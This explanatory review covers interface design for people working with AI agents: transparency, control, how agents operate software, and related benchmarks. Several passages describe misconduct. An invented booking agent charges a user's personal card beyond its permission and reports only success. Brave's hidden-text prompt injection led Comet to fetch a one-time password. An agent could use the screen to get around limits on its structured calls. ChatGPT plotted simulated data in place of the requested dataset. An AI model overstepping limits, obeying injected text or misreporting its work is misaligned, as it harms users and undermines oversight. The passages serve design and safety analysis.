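# Designing interfaces for people and AI agents who work together: transparency, controllability and compatible representations

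## What the three properties mean and where the ideas come from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using software, files or tools. People use agents to repair code, edit spreadsheets and book travel. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) describes them as acting on a user's behalf by running multi-step workflows in real software. The person and the agent meet at an interface, which shows the state of the software and accepts actions on it. An interface can be a window with buttons, a web page or a stream of text. Researchers in human–AI interaction, a branch of the study of how people use computers, name three properties an interface needs for people and agents to work together: transparency, controllability, and representations that both can use.

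*Terminal Is All You Need* (De Masi, 2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks a coding agent to fix a login bug. The agent opens the file that handles logins and finds that the code on line 42 never checks for a missing user. It shows the two lines it would add and asks whether to apply them. The programmer types "y". The agent saves the file and runs the tests, and all fourteen pass.

The programmer needs to see which file the agent wants to change and how, be able to refuse, and have some evidence afterwards that the fix worked. The agent needs the text of the file, a way to write to it, and test results it can read. The same few lines of text can meet both sets of needs. Meeting both is harder on a website that sells museum tickets. A calendar with the sold-out days in grey is clear to a person, but an agent working from a picture of the screen must first work out which squares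 are dates and where to click. The museum could instead offer only a programming interface, a set of commands that lets one program operate another. That would suit the agent but leave the person with nothing to look at. De Masi calls this the dual-audience problem.

Transparency is how far an interface lets a person find out what the agent has done, is doing and intends to do, and why. Much of it depends on the trace, the record the interface shows of the agent's plan, actions, stated reasons and results. Controllability is how far a person can direct, limit, stop, correct and reverse what the agent does. Representational compatibility is a fit between the forms people, agents and software use to hold and exchange information, so that little is lost when it is converted from one form to another. All three come in degrees. The "y" in the login example gives the programmer control over whether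 one edit is made, but not over how the agent looked for the bug.

### The gulfs of execution and evaluation

Much of the thinking behind these properties goes back to the mid-1980s, when psychologists were trying to explain why computers were so hard to use. *Direct Manipulation Interfaces* (Hutchins, Hollan and Norman, 1985) described two gaps between a person and a machine. The gulf of execution is between what the person wants and the actions the system makes available. The gulf of evaluation is between the state of the system and the person's understanding of whether they are closer to their goal.

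Norman (1986) credited the image of a gulf to Hollan and Hutchins. In *Cognitive Engineering*, he divided the crossing into seven stages: setting a goal, forming an intention, working out a sequence of actions, executing it, perceiving what the system shows, interpreting it, and evaluating it against the goal. He offered the stages as an approximation, since people skip some and repeat others. His example is a letter that doesn't look right in draft. The wish to improve its appearance gives the writer almost no hint of what to do. The writer has to turn it into "change the indented paragraphs to block paragraphs", then into replacing one formatting code with another throughout the file, then into keystrokes. Checking the result requires another intention, to format the file and print it.

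On the evaluation side, Hutchins and colleagues described an operator who wants to control how fast the water rises in a tank. The gauge shows only the current level, so the operator has to watch it over time and work out the rate in their head. The operator has all the necessary information, but not in the form they need. Displaying the rate would remove that work. An agent's trace can fail in the same way, by recording every step without showing what the person wants to know.

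An agent changes the gulf of execution by taking over the middle stages. The person states what should happen and the agent works out how. Studies of users suggest that a good part of the gulf then moves elsewhere, though De Masi writes that it "collapses". *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests for how well AI assistants support human agency, locates much of the remaining difficulty in "envisioning", which means foreseeing how the system will interpret a request. In *Characterizing Unintended Consequences in Human-GUI Agent Collaboration for Web Browsing* (2025), an interview study of agents that operate programs on screen, one participant compared the phrasing that worked to "AI prompt words".

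Better models should reduce some of those failures, such as missing a recipient because the user's nickname for a contact differed from the profile name. When a request is incomplete, a stronger model can guess at the unstated constraint or ask about it, but the person still has to know what the constraint is. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) reports that three participants struggled to turn their goals into concrete instructions. They tended to start with broad requests that omitted the assumptions and standards the work should follow, which left those decisions to the agent. Every participant liked being able to correct a single step, but five held back because they could not predict how a correction would change later steps. One complained that there was no way to revert a step. This was a small trial of an early prototype, but it shows that people can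 be afraid to use a control even when they have one.

The gulf of evaluation grows because the person now has to judge both the state of the software and what the agent did to bring it about. *SPEAR*, a position paper by Long and Chilton (2026), illustrates this with an invented case. A user asks an agent to book a flight to a conference. The company's payment account has expired, so the agent charges the user's personal card, which the booking page has on file, and reports only that it has booked the flight. The user doesn't know who paid. Instead of a message like "Your flight is confirmed," Long and Chilton would have the agent report that the flight costs $350 and lands at 12:30 p.m., half an hour past the user's deadline, next to buttons for finding an earlier flight and viewing the cancellation terms. The price and arrival time help the user evaluate the booking, and the buttons help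 them act on it. They argue that exposing more information is worth little unless users can compare it with what they intended and respond to a mismatch.

An agent adds a second crossing, between itself and the software, that the 1980s analysis had no need to consider. The agent must turn its plan into commands or clicks, then check the screen or output to see whether they worked. An error can therefore arise between person and agent or between agent and software, and the person may not be able to tell which. For example, if the agent buys museum tickets for the wrong Saturday, it may have misunderstood the request or misread the calendar.

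### From direct manipulation to appropriate reliance

The older debate was about whether people should have agents at all or better tools. Shneiderman's *Direct Manipulation* (1983) looked at the systems whose users were most enthusiastic, including full-screen text editors, the spreadsheet VisiCalc and video games. In these systems the object of interest stays visible, actions are quick, small and reversible, and people point and move things instead of typing commands. His favourite example was driving, where the driver turns the wheel and sees the road swing round, instead of typing LEFT 30 DEGREES and then another command to find out where the car is pointing. Two requirements from this work still apply to agents, that effects show at once and that people can undo them. The meaning of "transparent" has changed, however. Shneiderman wrote that the computer "becomes transparent" when the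 user stops noticing it and concentrates on the task, whereas a transparent agent is one whose workings people can see.

Hutchins and colleagues explained the appeal of direct manipulation by contrasting two metaphors. In a "model world" the user acts on the objects themselves. In a "conversation" the user describes what should happen, and the interface becomes an intermediary to a world the user cannot see. An agent that takes requests in plain language brings back the conversation, so the user again cannot see the world being acted on. It also brings back the advantages that Hutchins and colleagues acknowledged: a description can cover a whole class of objects, and a script handles a repetitive job better than pointing does. In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star office computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think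 of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant, agent or coworker. They were curious which of the two users would prefer.

Norman had already seen the risk in the second kind, which is that a powerful, intelligent system can turn its user into a passive observer. He compared the feeling to being a bystander while unexplained operations take place. He proposed building tools that make their operations and assumptions visible. He did not think simple tools were the answer. He owned a program for building pinball games and found it delightful, but he was no good at it and wished it would do what he intended instead of what he actually did.

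By the late 1990s, researchers had split between those building software agents and those improving direct manipulation. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) proposed combining the two approaches. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the system can take the lead, so the designer has to decide when the system should act, ask or do nothing. Horvitz's test system, LookOut, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability and the likely benefits and drawbacks of each option, it waited, asked, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to correct. If it could not identify a day, it showed the relevant week and left the rest to the user.

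The decision to act follows from expected value. Let p be the probability that the user has the goal in question. Let b be what the user gains if the system acts on a goal the user does have, compared with doing nothing, and c what the user loses if the system acts on a goal the user does not have. Acting is the better choice when p × b is greater than (1 − p) × c, which gives a threshold:

p* = c / (b + c)

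If an unwanted action does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should act unprompted only when it is more than 90 percent sure the action is wanted. When c is close to zero, as when a coding agent opens a file to read it, the system can act even if that probability is low. Charging a personal card has a much larger c. This reasoning is easier to apply to current agents than the numbers are. LookOut had only one goal to estimate, and its designers trained it on about a thousand messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that earlier systems of this sort could recognise only a limited set of intentions, and that current ones are much less limited. An agent that accepts any request has no short list of goals to which it can assign probabilities.

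Engineers of aircraft and control rooms were meanwhile asking how much of a job to automate. A familiar ten-step scale ran from full human control to full automation, so any increase in the machine's control looked like a decrease in the person's. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) set out a framework for deciding which functions to automate and to what extent. They distinguish four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each can be anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. The agent in the login example gathers and analyses information without help and proposes the action, but it carries out the edit only when the programmer approves. It therefore makes little sense to ask how autonomous an agent is without specifying the function. Parasuraman and colleagues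 also stress that automation changes what people do and doesn't simply replace it. The programmer who no longer writes the fix now has to review it, which takes a different skill.

How well people review a machine's work depends on how much they trust it. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) distinguish misuse, which is relying on automation where one should not, from disuse, which is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex, or the situation too unexpected, for anyone to understand the automation completely. Most users of an agent are in that position most of the time. On this view, an interface that makes people trust an agent more is an improvement only if they trusted it too little before. In Long and Chilton's example of an agent, a traveller who has had several good bookings starts to check only the summary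 instead of the full itinerary. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the summary leaves out something like the payment card.

### Two kinds of fit

Authors use "compatible representations" in two senses. The first, agent–interface fit, is the match between the form a model works in, mostly text, and the form in which software shows its state and accepts actions. De Masi calls this representational compatibility. The second, human–agent fit, is the match between the person's and the agent's understanding of the task, the situation and each other's abilities. In *Meaningful human control*, Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) ask for "mutually compatible representations" in this second sense.

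An agent can have agent–interface fit without human–agent fit, or the reverse. In Long and Chilton's example, agent–interface fit was excellent, since the agent easily found the saved card on the booking page and paid. Human–agent fit failed because the agent treated permission to book a flight as permission to choose how to pay. The museum agent may have the opposite problem, understanding that its user wants two tickets for Saturday afternoon but being unable to work the calendar. A better description of the page would help the museum agent but not the traveller, who needed an agent that stopped to ask about the card.

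The human side of this is older than AI agents. Norman distinguished the designer's model of a system from the model the user forms, and wanted the two to be compatible. This is difficult because users never see the designer's model. They build their own from what the system shows them, including its manuals and error messages. In a footnote, he mentioned another model to worry about, the one "an intelligent program might construct" of its user. With AI agents, this model has become a central problem because the agent acts on it and the user often has no way to inspect it.

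Two works extend the language of gulfs to cover such mismatches. *Making Abstraction Concrete* (2026) adds a gulf of abstraction, the misalignment between the user's mental model and the way the system represents information. *Making Software Meaningful* (2026) argues that designers may be unable to bridge the gulf when the user and the software share no common meaning, however much they adjust the interface. If that is right, a detailed trace will not help a person and an agent who use "affordable" or "done" differently until somebody notices the difference.

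### Other ways to divide the field

These three properties are not a standard list. De Masi, who argues more broadly that text terminals have the right properties by default, names representational compatibility, transparency and low barriers to human participation. De Masi splits control between the last two. The ability to pause, redirect or undo without expert knowledge comes under low barriers, and the approval step before an edit comes under transparency.

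An interface can have a low barrier without giving people much control, or the reverse, which is a reason to treat control as a separate property. The barrier affects only who can use the controls that an interface already has. A chat box that accepts any request in plain language has a very low barrier, but it gives the person little control if nothing can stop the agent once it has started. Programmers' version-control software, which stores successive states of a project, lets an expert restore an earlier state but is close to useless to a beginner.

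Holter and El-Assady (2024), in *Deconstructing Human-AI Collaboration*, divide collaboration differently, into agency, interaction and adaptation, after a literature review and interviews with nine researchers. By agency they mean who is in control and responsible for decisions. This overlaps with controllability, but it describes how a system divides control, not how easily a person can take it back. They also complain that the field uses terms like "human-AI teaming" and "hybrid intelligence" interchangeably for systems with different characteristics, and that separate research communities discuss equivalent ideas under different names. Two of Long and Chilton's five headings concern change over time: what an agent should carry forward from earlier tasks, and how people revise their trust as they learn what it can do. An interface that suits both parties on the first day can stop suiting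 them later, when the agent has saved a one-off preference as a rule or the person has stopped reading the itinerary.

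## How agents read and operate software: screenshots, structured descriptions and code

Suppose a person asks an agent to change the March rent in cell B7 of a household budget spreadsheet from 1,200 to 1,350. The agent can reach the cell by looking at the screen and clicking, by reading a text description of the screen, by calling the spreadsheet program's programming interface, or by writing code that edits the file. The person wants the same result whichever route the agent takes, but the routes differ in agent–interface fit, which is how well each one suits the model.

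### Four routes to one cell

On the first route, the agent receives a screenshot and has to find the cell where the rent row meets the March column. It clicks at a pair of coordinates, say 412 pixels across and 318 down, types 1350 and presses Enter. A second screenshot shows whether the figure changed. Some systems divide this work between models. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2026) timed one such system, Agent S2, in *OSWorld-Human*. In Agent S2, a large model writes the next step in words, a smaller vision model turns the words into coordinates, and the large model checks the new screenshot.

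Misplaced clicks are a common failure. GTA1, another agent in the same study, had to make Bing the default search engine in a browser. Its planner correctly chose to click in the list of search engines, but the vision model kept producing coordinates near the tab bar. One such loop lasted 18 steps, took 27 minutes and cost $8.47, and the agent ran out of steps before it finished. Small, crowded targets are especially difficult. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025) tested OpenAI's Atlas browser in October 2025 on calendars much like the museum's. Atlas often failed to select the right day, sometimes after several minutes of trying.

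The second route uses the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the elements on a screen that operating systems and browsers maintain for screen readers. Vardanyan, whose company makes a browser agent, gives the example of a web form with a box for "Total Weight (kg)". The page's code takes more than 100 lines to describe that box, while the tree takes two lines to give its label, its type, the fact that it is required, and a reference number, 39. The agent issues a command to type a value into element 39, without using screen coordinates.

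Cell B7 is harder because the spreadsheet doesn't list its cells in the tree. Google Sheets draws its grid on a canvas, a part of the page that works like a picture, and Vardanyan notes that a canvas does not expose its individual elements. Some other pages have buttons without labels. The tree may also fail to show that a dialog box is covering a button, and then the agent tries to press something it can't reach.

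On the third route, the agent receives data from the program, for example a record showing that cell B7 on Sheet1 holds the number 1200 and no formula. It acts by sending a call that names an operation and its arguments, such as setting the value of Sheet1!B7 to 1350. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a review of research on agents, point out that the program receiving such a call can check who is calling, reject badly formed arguments and log the call. But it cannot detect a mistake in a well-formed call, such as one that changes B8 instead of B7. Many programs have no interface for such calls, or one that covers only some of their functions.

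The fourth route is code. The agent receives text, such as a list of files, the contents of the sheet and any error messages. It writes a few lines of Python that open the file, set B7, save, and print the cell as a check. The same script could change ten thousand cells. But the code may edit the file without going through the spreadsheet program, so totals that depend on B7 can keep their old values until that program recalculates them. If the person has the budget open, their window may still show 1,200, and saving from that window can overwrite the agent's change.

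### What screenshots and clicks lose

*ASIL* (Xie and Chen, 2026) formally describes two losses that occur when agents operate software through screenshots and clicks, one in what the agent observes and one in how it acts. The paper's system, the Agent-Software Interaction Layer (ASIL), gives agents structured descriptions and named operations instead.

Let s be the full state of the software, including formulas, hidden columns and settings, and let Pix(s) be the picture on the screen. Two different states can produce the same picture:

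Pix(s₁) = Pix(s₂) although s₁ ≠ s₂

Cell B7 may show 1,200 because someone typed it or because a formula copies it from February. Typing over the number is harmless if it was typed but breaks the link if it came from a formula. The agent can find out by selecting the cell and reading the formula bar, but it has to do so unprompted. ASIL replaces Pix with a function Φ, designed to give different descriptions to states that differ in ways relevant to the task. How well this works depends on whether the designers foresaw what would be relevant. If they left out cell comments, ASIL will still give the agent identical descriptions of two sheets that differ only in their comments.

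The second loss is that one intention expands into many small movements. "Set B7 to 1350" is a single operation a, which the agent on the first route must carry out as a sequence m₁, …, mₖ of clicks and keystrokes. Each movement is a chance to fail. If every step succeeds with probability p, errors are independent and the agent never repairs one, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. At 98 percent reliability per step:

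0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90 and 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

An agent that completes nine out of ten five-step tasks completes about one in three 50-step tasks. To complete nine out of ten 50-step tasks, it would need to get 99.8 percent of steps right.

Agents do better than this formula suggests because they notice some of their mistakes. If an agent repaired half its errors, the effective failure rate would fall to 1 percent per step, and a 50-step task would succeed about 60 percent of the time. Abhyankar and colleagues found that GTA1 escaped 54 percent of the loops that its misplaced clicks caused, though often after many wasted steps.

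The formula also makes structured actions look better than they are, because one action can contain several decisions. In a payroll task that Xie and Chen describe, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used up 15 keypress actions trying to paste a table into a spreadsheet. Through ASIL, it wrote the whole table with one action, which passed all six of the task's checks. The model still had to get six things right in that one action.

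### Testing structured access: ASIL

The idea of designing an interface for the model came from coding agents. In 2024, John Yang and colleagues built SWE-agent, which gave a language model its own commands for searching a code project, editing files and running tests. It solved 12.5 percent of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real issues from software projects, on the first attempt. Coding agents have long since passed that score, but Zhu and Cai draw a more lasting lesson from SWE-agent, that changing the commands and feedback can change what an agent achieves with the same model. CodeAct, by Xingyao Wang and colleagues, appeared the same year and let models act by writing Python, so that one language could replace many tool formats. Xie and Chen set out to bring the approach to programs that people operate through windows and menus.

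Each program has an adapter that describes the program's state in JSON, a text format for structured data, and accepts a fixed set of actions. The adapter for the spreadsheet program LibreOffice Calc reads the spreadsheet file, lists the cells with their values and formulas, and writes changes back. Other adapters run scripts inside the program or call a web service. The benchmark covers 15 applications and 380 tasks, 80 of which involve more than one application. Agents using ASIL and agents using screenshots had the same task definitions, starting files and validators (programs that check the software's final state). ASIL runs had a limit of 15 steps and used fewer than five on average, while screenshot runs had a limit of 50.

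The table gives the scores, in percent, for GPT-5.4 and for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which the paper calls sonnet4.6.

| Tasks | GPT-5.4, ASIL | GPT-5.4, screenshots | sonnet4.6, ASIL | sonnet4.6, screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creative media (120) | 75.8 | 11.7 | 81.2 | 29.2 |
| Office and diagrams (80) | 85.0 | 1.2 | 74.3 | 7.5 |
| Developer tools (60) | 91.7 | 6.7 | 89.8 | 51.7 |
| Files and email (40) | 92.5 | 12.5 | 94.4 | 72.5 |
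| Several applications (80) | 73.8 | 1.2 | 75.1 | 0.0 |
| All (380) | 81.6 | 6.6 | 81.2 | 26.6 |

Xie and Chen report a confound in this comparison. The ASIL prompts included hints from the validators about what would count as success, and the screenshot prompts did not. To measure the effect, they ran GPT-5.4 through ASIL on 30 tasks with and without the hints. It passed 29 with them and 26 without. That 10-point advantage is far too small to explain the 75-point gap.

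The screenshot agents' poor results are harder to explain. GPT-5.4 completed only one of the 80 office tasks from screenshots. In other studies, it also worked from the screen but passed 59.1 percent of the desktop tasks in Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *GUI vs. CLI*, and 75.2 percent of those in *OpenComputer* (2026). ASIL's tasks are deliberately harder, because the agent has to carry out whole workflows with none of the intermediate work done for it. Xie and Chen therefore also selected 60 easier tasks, meant to resemble OSWorld, a widely used test of agents on ordinary desktop programs. GPT-5.4's score rose only to 15.0 percent on these tasks, and sonnet4.6's to 53.3 percent. Sonnet 4.6 scores 72.1 percent on the current version of OSWorld, with a limit of 100 steps. Some of the gap in the table probably comes from how the screenshot agents were set up, so the gap is a poor estimate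 of the effect of the format alone.

Xie and Chen's comparisons of ASIL with other structured interfaces provide cleaner evidence, because they gave no hints for either interface and kept the model and step limit the same. On 60 LibreOffice tasks, ASIL beat UNO, LibreOffice's own programming interface, by 28 to 38 points, even though UNO exposes everything that a script can do in the program. On 20 tasks in the diagram editor draw.io, they compared ASIL with draw.io's own interface for agents, which uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI applications to call tools. GPT-5.4 did equally well with both, and sonnet4.6 did better with draw.io's. A structured interface can evidently still work poorly if its operations are too low-level for the model. When a program already has an interface built for agents, adding another layer may not help.

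ASIL did worst at editing photographs. GPT-5.4 fully completed none of 24 difficult tasks in the image editor GIMP. A JSON record can list an image's layers and dimensions, but it can't show whether a retouched sky looks natural. Adding screenshots didn't help by itself. The average score on another set of 44 GIMP tasks was 44.1 without screenshots and 43.7 with them. Xie and Chen suspect that the agent also lacked suitable actions for visual edits.

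### Accessibility trees in practice

Writing an adapter for every program takes work, but many programs already have an accessibility tree. *TACTILE* (Liu, Zhong and Shi, 2026) describes a set of tools, mainly for Macs, that existing agents can call to make use of this tree. Tactile first looks for a control in the tree, then for visible text that it can locate by text recognition, and uses the picture only when neither works. The agent receives a short list of candidates, each with a name, a position, the actions it supports and a note of where the evidence came from. If the agent chooses the enabled Send button, for example, Tactile presses it through the operating system when possible and otherwise clicks on it.

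On a set of Mac tasks, Tactile raised the success rate of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, from 41.1 to 50.0 percent. The rate rose more in programs with useful trees (from 45.2 to 55.3 percent) than in those without (from 27.8 to 33.3 percent). Liu and colleagues also report gains for three other agents, but these are upper bounds. For each task, they compared a single run without Tactile to the best of three results, one without it and two with it. Extra attempts would raise the score even if Tactile made no difference.

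Accessibility trees can be slow to generate. When Abhyankar and colleagues tested Agent S2 on one task in each of nine applications, generating the tree took between 3 and 26 seconds. The LibreOffice programs, whose windows can contain thousands of elements, were among the slowest. The tree also added thousands of tokens, the units of text a model reads, to every prompt. On the Calc task, the agent needed 14 steps with screenshots alone but reached its limit of 50 when it had the tree as well. When the researchers also drew numbered marks on the screenshot, it needed 10. In GIMP, the tree cut the steps from 49 to 17. The tree can therefore help or hinder an agent, but one task per application is too few to show how often it does each.

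The delay depends partly on the implementation. Tactile read the tree of a Zoom window with more than 400 elements in under a second, and it filters the result before passing it to the model. Most of the waiting in the OSWorld-Human study had other causes, with Agent S2 spending 76 to 96 percent of its time on the large model's planning and on checking its own work. An agent took 12 minutes to change the line spacing of two paragraphs, which Abhyankar and colleagues think a novice could do in under 30 seconds.

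### Is the gap closing?

When OSWorld appeared in 2024, the best agent completed less than 12.2 percent of its 369 tasks, while people completed 72.4 percent. Agents have since passed that human score. In May, *Towards Universal Digital Agents* (2026) reported scores of 78.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 78.7 percent for GPT-5.5. By August, Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results for a revised version of the test, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0 percent. That agent used only the screen, without an accessibility tree or code. The highest score, 90.2 percent, came from an agent that can also run code, but it uses a different setup, so the difference of about four points doesn't measure the value of code.

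These scores weaken the argument from step reliability. OSWorld tasks take agents about 30 steps on average, so by the formula above, an agent that finishes 86 percent of them must get about 99.5 percent of its steps right or repair its errors. With 99.5 percent reliability per step, an agent would complete a 50-step task about 78 percent of the time instead of 36 percent.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, attribute the improvement largely to training. Two years earlier, agents needed numbered overlays or a separate model to click accurately. Now the same model that writes code can write click coordinates as ordinary text. They gave Google's Gemini Flash models the same operations through a screen and through a text interface, on tasks such as navigating a simulated building and marking objects in videos. Scores for the two formats were within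 four points of each other on all four kinds of task, and the screen was slightly ahead on two. However, Aggarwal and Welleck designed the screens themselves, with clear buttons and keyboard shortcuts, and many commercial websites are less clean. Their result suggests that a current model loses little by working from pictures when the interface is clean.

Zhou and colleagues compared the two approaches on more ordinary software, using 440 tasks in 18 desktop programs. Each task had the same goal, starting state and checks for every agent. One group of agents could use only the screen, while the other could use only a set of ready-made commands for each program and was not allowed to edit the files with its own code. The best screen agent, GPT-5.4, passed 59.1 percent of the tasks. The best command-line agent, which ran the newer GPT-5.5, passed 48.2 percent. GPT-5.4 passed 24.3 percent when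 using commands.

Missing commands explain much of this. The original commands could satisfy only 37.6 percent of the individual checks. When Zhou and colleagues filled the gaps, the best command-line score rose to 69.3 percent, but they treat that figure as an upper bound because they used information from the checks to decide what to fix. Some other failures occurred because agents using commands bypass the human interface, which has many of the program's conventions built in. For example, a person who adds an object through a menu automatically gets the program's default name for it, whereas an agent using commands may have to know the name and supply it.

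How well an agent works with spreadsheets depends greatly on the commands it is given. GPT-5.4 passed 61.1 percent of Zhou and colleagues' spreadsheet tasks when it used the screen and none when it used the original commands. Through ASIL, it passed all 20 of Xie and Chen's Calc tasks. The tasks are different, but the original commands and ASIL both give structured access to LibreOffice Calc. An agent given a few poorly chosen commands may do worse than one left to use the screen.

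Structured access has a clearer advantage in speed. In Zhou and colleagues' test, the best command-line agent took 188 seconds per task and the best screen agent took 456. In *OpenComputer*, a command-line agent averaged 141 seconds, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 288 and 622 using the screen. Commands also help when a task involves many items. *Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (2026) tested agents on 45 phone tasks chosen to favour commands. Every command-line agent beat every screen agent, as expected given that choice of tasks. The largest gaps, about 52 and 41 points, came when the agent had to rank or total a set of items or filter them by several conditions. A phone screen shows only a few entries at a time, while a short script can go through all of them.

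Success rates alone miss this difference. Abhyankar and colleagues propose a weighted efficiency score, based on the steps that people need for each OSWorld task. A successful task counts for the number of human steps divided by the number of agent steps, and a failed task counts for zero. They then multiply the average by

1 − (average steps on failed tasks / maximum steps allowed)

so that an agent loses more for failing slowly. One version of Agent S2 scored 41.4 percent on ordinary OSWorld scoring and 15.6 percent on this measure. They also found that people could do several actions from one view of the screen. Calc tasks took 13.2 actions on average, but only 4.5 separate looks. An agent that grouped its actions in the same way could save much of its time without changing format.

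Longer tasks expose different weaknesses. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) contains 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent must use receipts, bank records and emails to file an expense claim, and a new message changes the task partway through. When the benchmark came out in June 2026, the best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6 percent of the tasks and had a partial-credit score of 54.8 percent. Later models have scored higher. OpenAI reports 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, at about 40 minutes per task. Steel.dev, which tracks published results, lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 77.9 percent partial credit and 41.7 percent full completion. The settings varied, so these scores can't be used to rank the models.

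Most failures in the original test came from agents forgetting constraints, missing messages that arrived during the task, guessing when they should have asked, and skipping checks, rather than from trouble with clicking. A better description of the email program would not have helped an agent that never rechecked its inbox. On tasks like these, how well the interface suits the agent matters less than whether the agent keeps track of what the person wants.

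### Precision, coverage and what the person can see

Zhu and Cai describe the choice of how an agent operates software as a trade-off between explicit meaning and coverage. A programming interface defines exactly what each operation does but covers only the functions that someone has exposed. Through the screen, an agent can reach almost any control a person can use, but what a click does depends on what is under the pointer. ASIL works only with programs that have at least one open point of access, such as a readable file format, a scripting language or a web service. Adding a program is getting easier. Given a 97-line description of a code-hosting service, GPT-5.4 produced a working adapter with one view and two actions in about 25 seconds, though people still had to find the point of access and write the description.

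Zhu and Cai recommend that agents use structured calls where these are good enough and the screen for everything else, with the same permissions for both. Otherwise an agent could use the screen to get around limits on its structured calls. For instance, if a company's payment interface blocks transfers above $500, the agent should not be able to make one on the bank's website.

The format also affects what the person can follow. When an agent clicks on cell B7 and types, someone watching sees the cell change, but a programming call or script may leave nothing to see. *LUMOS* (Thota, 2026) proposes separate views, with windows and buttons for people and a structured description for the agent. The agent reads the description but acts through the visible controls, even where a direct call would be more efficient. Thota has built a Windows prototype and tried it in Notepad, but has not yet run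 the planned comparison with screenshot agents.

ASIL does the opposite. It acts directly and produces a picture of the program after each step for people to inspect. This gives the person the view that Xie and Chen consider inadequate for the agent. If the agent replaces the formula in B7 with a typed number, the picture still shows 1,350, and only the structured record shows the change. The person would have to read that record to notice, and most people find a long JSON file hard to read. De Masi argues that text terminals avoid this difference in views because the person and the agent read the same text.

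Accessibility labels come closer to serving both people and agents. Liu and colleagues point out that an unlabelled button is a problem for screen-reader users and agents, so labelling it helps both. The label can also make an agent's record of its actions easier for people to read, by replacing a pair of coordinates with "pressed Send".

A page's underlying text can also include content that the agent reads but the user does not see. Vardanyan describes how the security team at Brave, a browser company, demonstrated this on Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. The team hid instructions in a web page as white text on a white background and in comments in the page's code. When a user asked for a summary of the page, Comet followed the hidden instructions and fetched a one-time password from the user's email.

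## How people and agents come to share an understanding of the task

An agent can operate a travel website correctly and still book the wrong trip, which is a failure of human–agent fit. In *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues describe a user who asks for a business trip and gives the destination, preferred airlines and meeting times. The agent plans a holiday instead, with scenic flights that have several layovers, a luxury resort far from the meetings, and guided tours.

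### What has to match

The person and the agent need the same goal, including the purposes the person never states. They also need compatible understandings of the situation. Bansal and colleagues imagine a shopping agent that finds that the cheaper model of a part won't work for the user, so it buys a more expensive one. The user doesn't know this and thinks the part is overpriced. The agent, in turn, may not know how little the user can spend.

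The person and the agent also need a shared understanding of who does what, who decides and what each can do. In another example from Bansal and colleagues, a user asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4, to chart a public dataset on leaves, and it plotted simulated data instead. ChatGPT could browse the web, but the tool it used to run code had no internet access. A user who knew only about the browsing would have expected real measurements.

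A person's and an agent's understandings of a task can be compatible without being identical. In *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, Cila (2022) explains this using the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of cooperation, which requires that the participants' subplans "mesh". Suppose two flatmates agree to clean their living room, one because she wants a clean home and the other because he hopes to find a lost earphone. Their different motives don't matter. But if one intends to buy an expensive ecological cleaner and the other intends to use the cheap one under the sink, they have a problem, even though both want the room clean.

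Bratman also distinguishes two ways of working from a shared plan. In "prepackaged cooperation", the flatmates agree that one will vacuum before work and the other will mop in the evening, and then they don't interact further. In full collaboration, they also adjust to each other as they work. For example, one fills the mop bucket when the other has nearly finished vacuuming. An agent that gets a plan approved and then works alone is engaged in prepackaged cooperation, which is good enough until something happens that the plan doesn't cover.

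### Responsibility for what an agent does

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want this match for a moral reason. They ask how people can remain responsible for systems that act without direct human control, a question that first arose over autonomous weapons. Their answer builds on two conditions for "meaningful human control".

The tracking condition requires the system's behaviour to respond to the relevant human reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature but not humidity. The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to have a proper moral and technical understanding of its capabilities and possible effects. The flight-booking agent that charged its user's personal card fails the tracking condition because the user's reasons for keeping work and private spending separate did not affect what it did. It also fails the tracing condition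 if nobody involved realised that it could use a saved card.

The Delft researchers turn these conditions into four properties that engineers can work on. The second is that people and agents have mutually compatible representations, including of who has which role. In their example, the driver of a supervised self-driving car believes the car is in control, while the car's software treats the driver as being in control, so each leaves the steering to the other. The same thing can happen in an office if a person expects an agent to check the totals before it sends an invoice, but the agent's instructions are written as if the person has already checked them.

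Designers have to decide how much the person and the agent each need to represent. A car approaching a pedestrian may need only the pedestrian's position and path, or it may also need to estimate the pedestrian's age and intentions. In hiring software, the applicant, the employer and the system need to mean the same thing by "teamwork", which is much harder to specify than a position on a road.

The third property concerns what people can actually do about a problem. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues argue that nobody should carry more responsibility than they have authority, or hold more authority than they have ability to use:

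responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Ability includes having enough time and the right tools. A driver may have final authority over a car, but that authority is of little use if the alarm sounds a second before the crash. A manager who approves a hiring system's recommendations without examining the candidates is in a similar position. So is someone who can reject an agent's changes to a program but can't read code. Asking this person for approval makes them responsible for something they can't judge. The interface could instead let them try the changed program, or send the code to someone who can read it.

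### Questions and common ground

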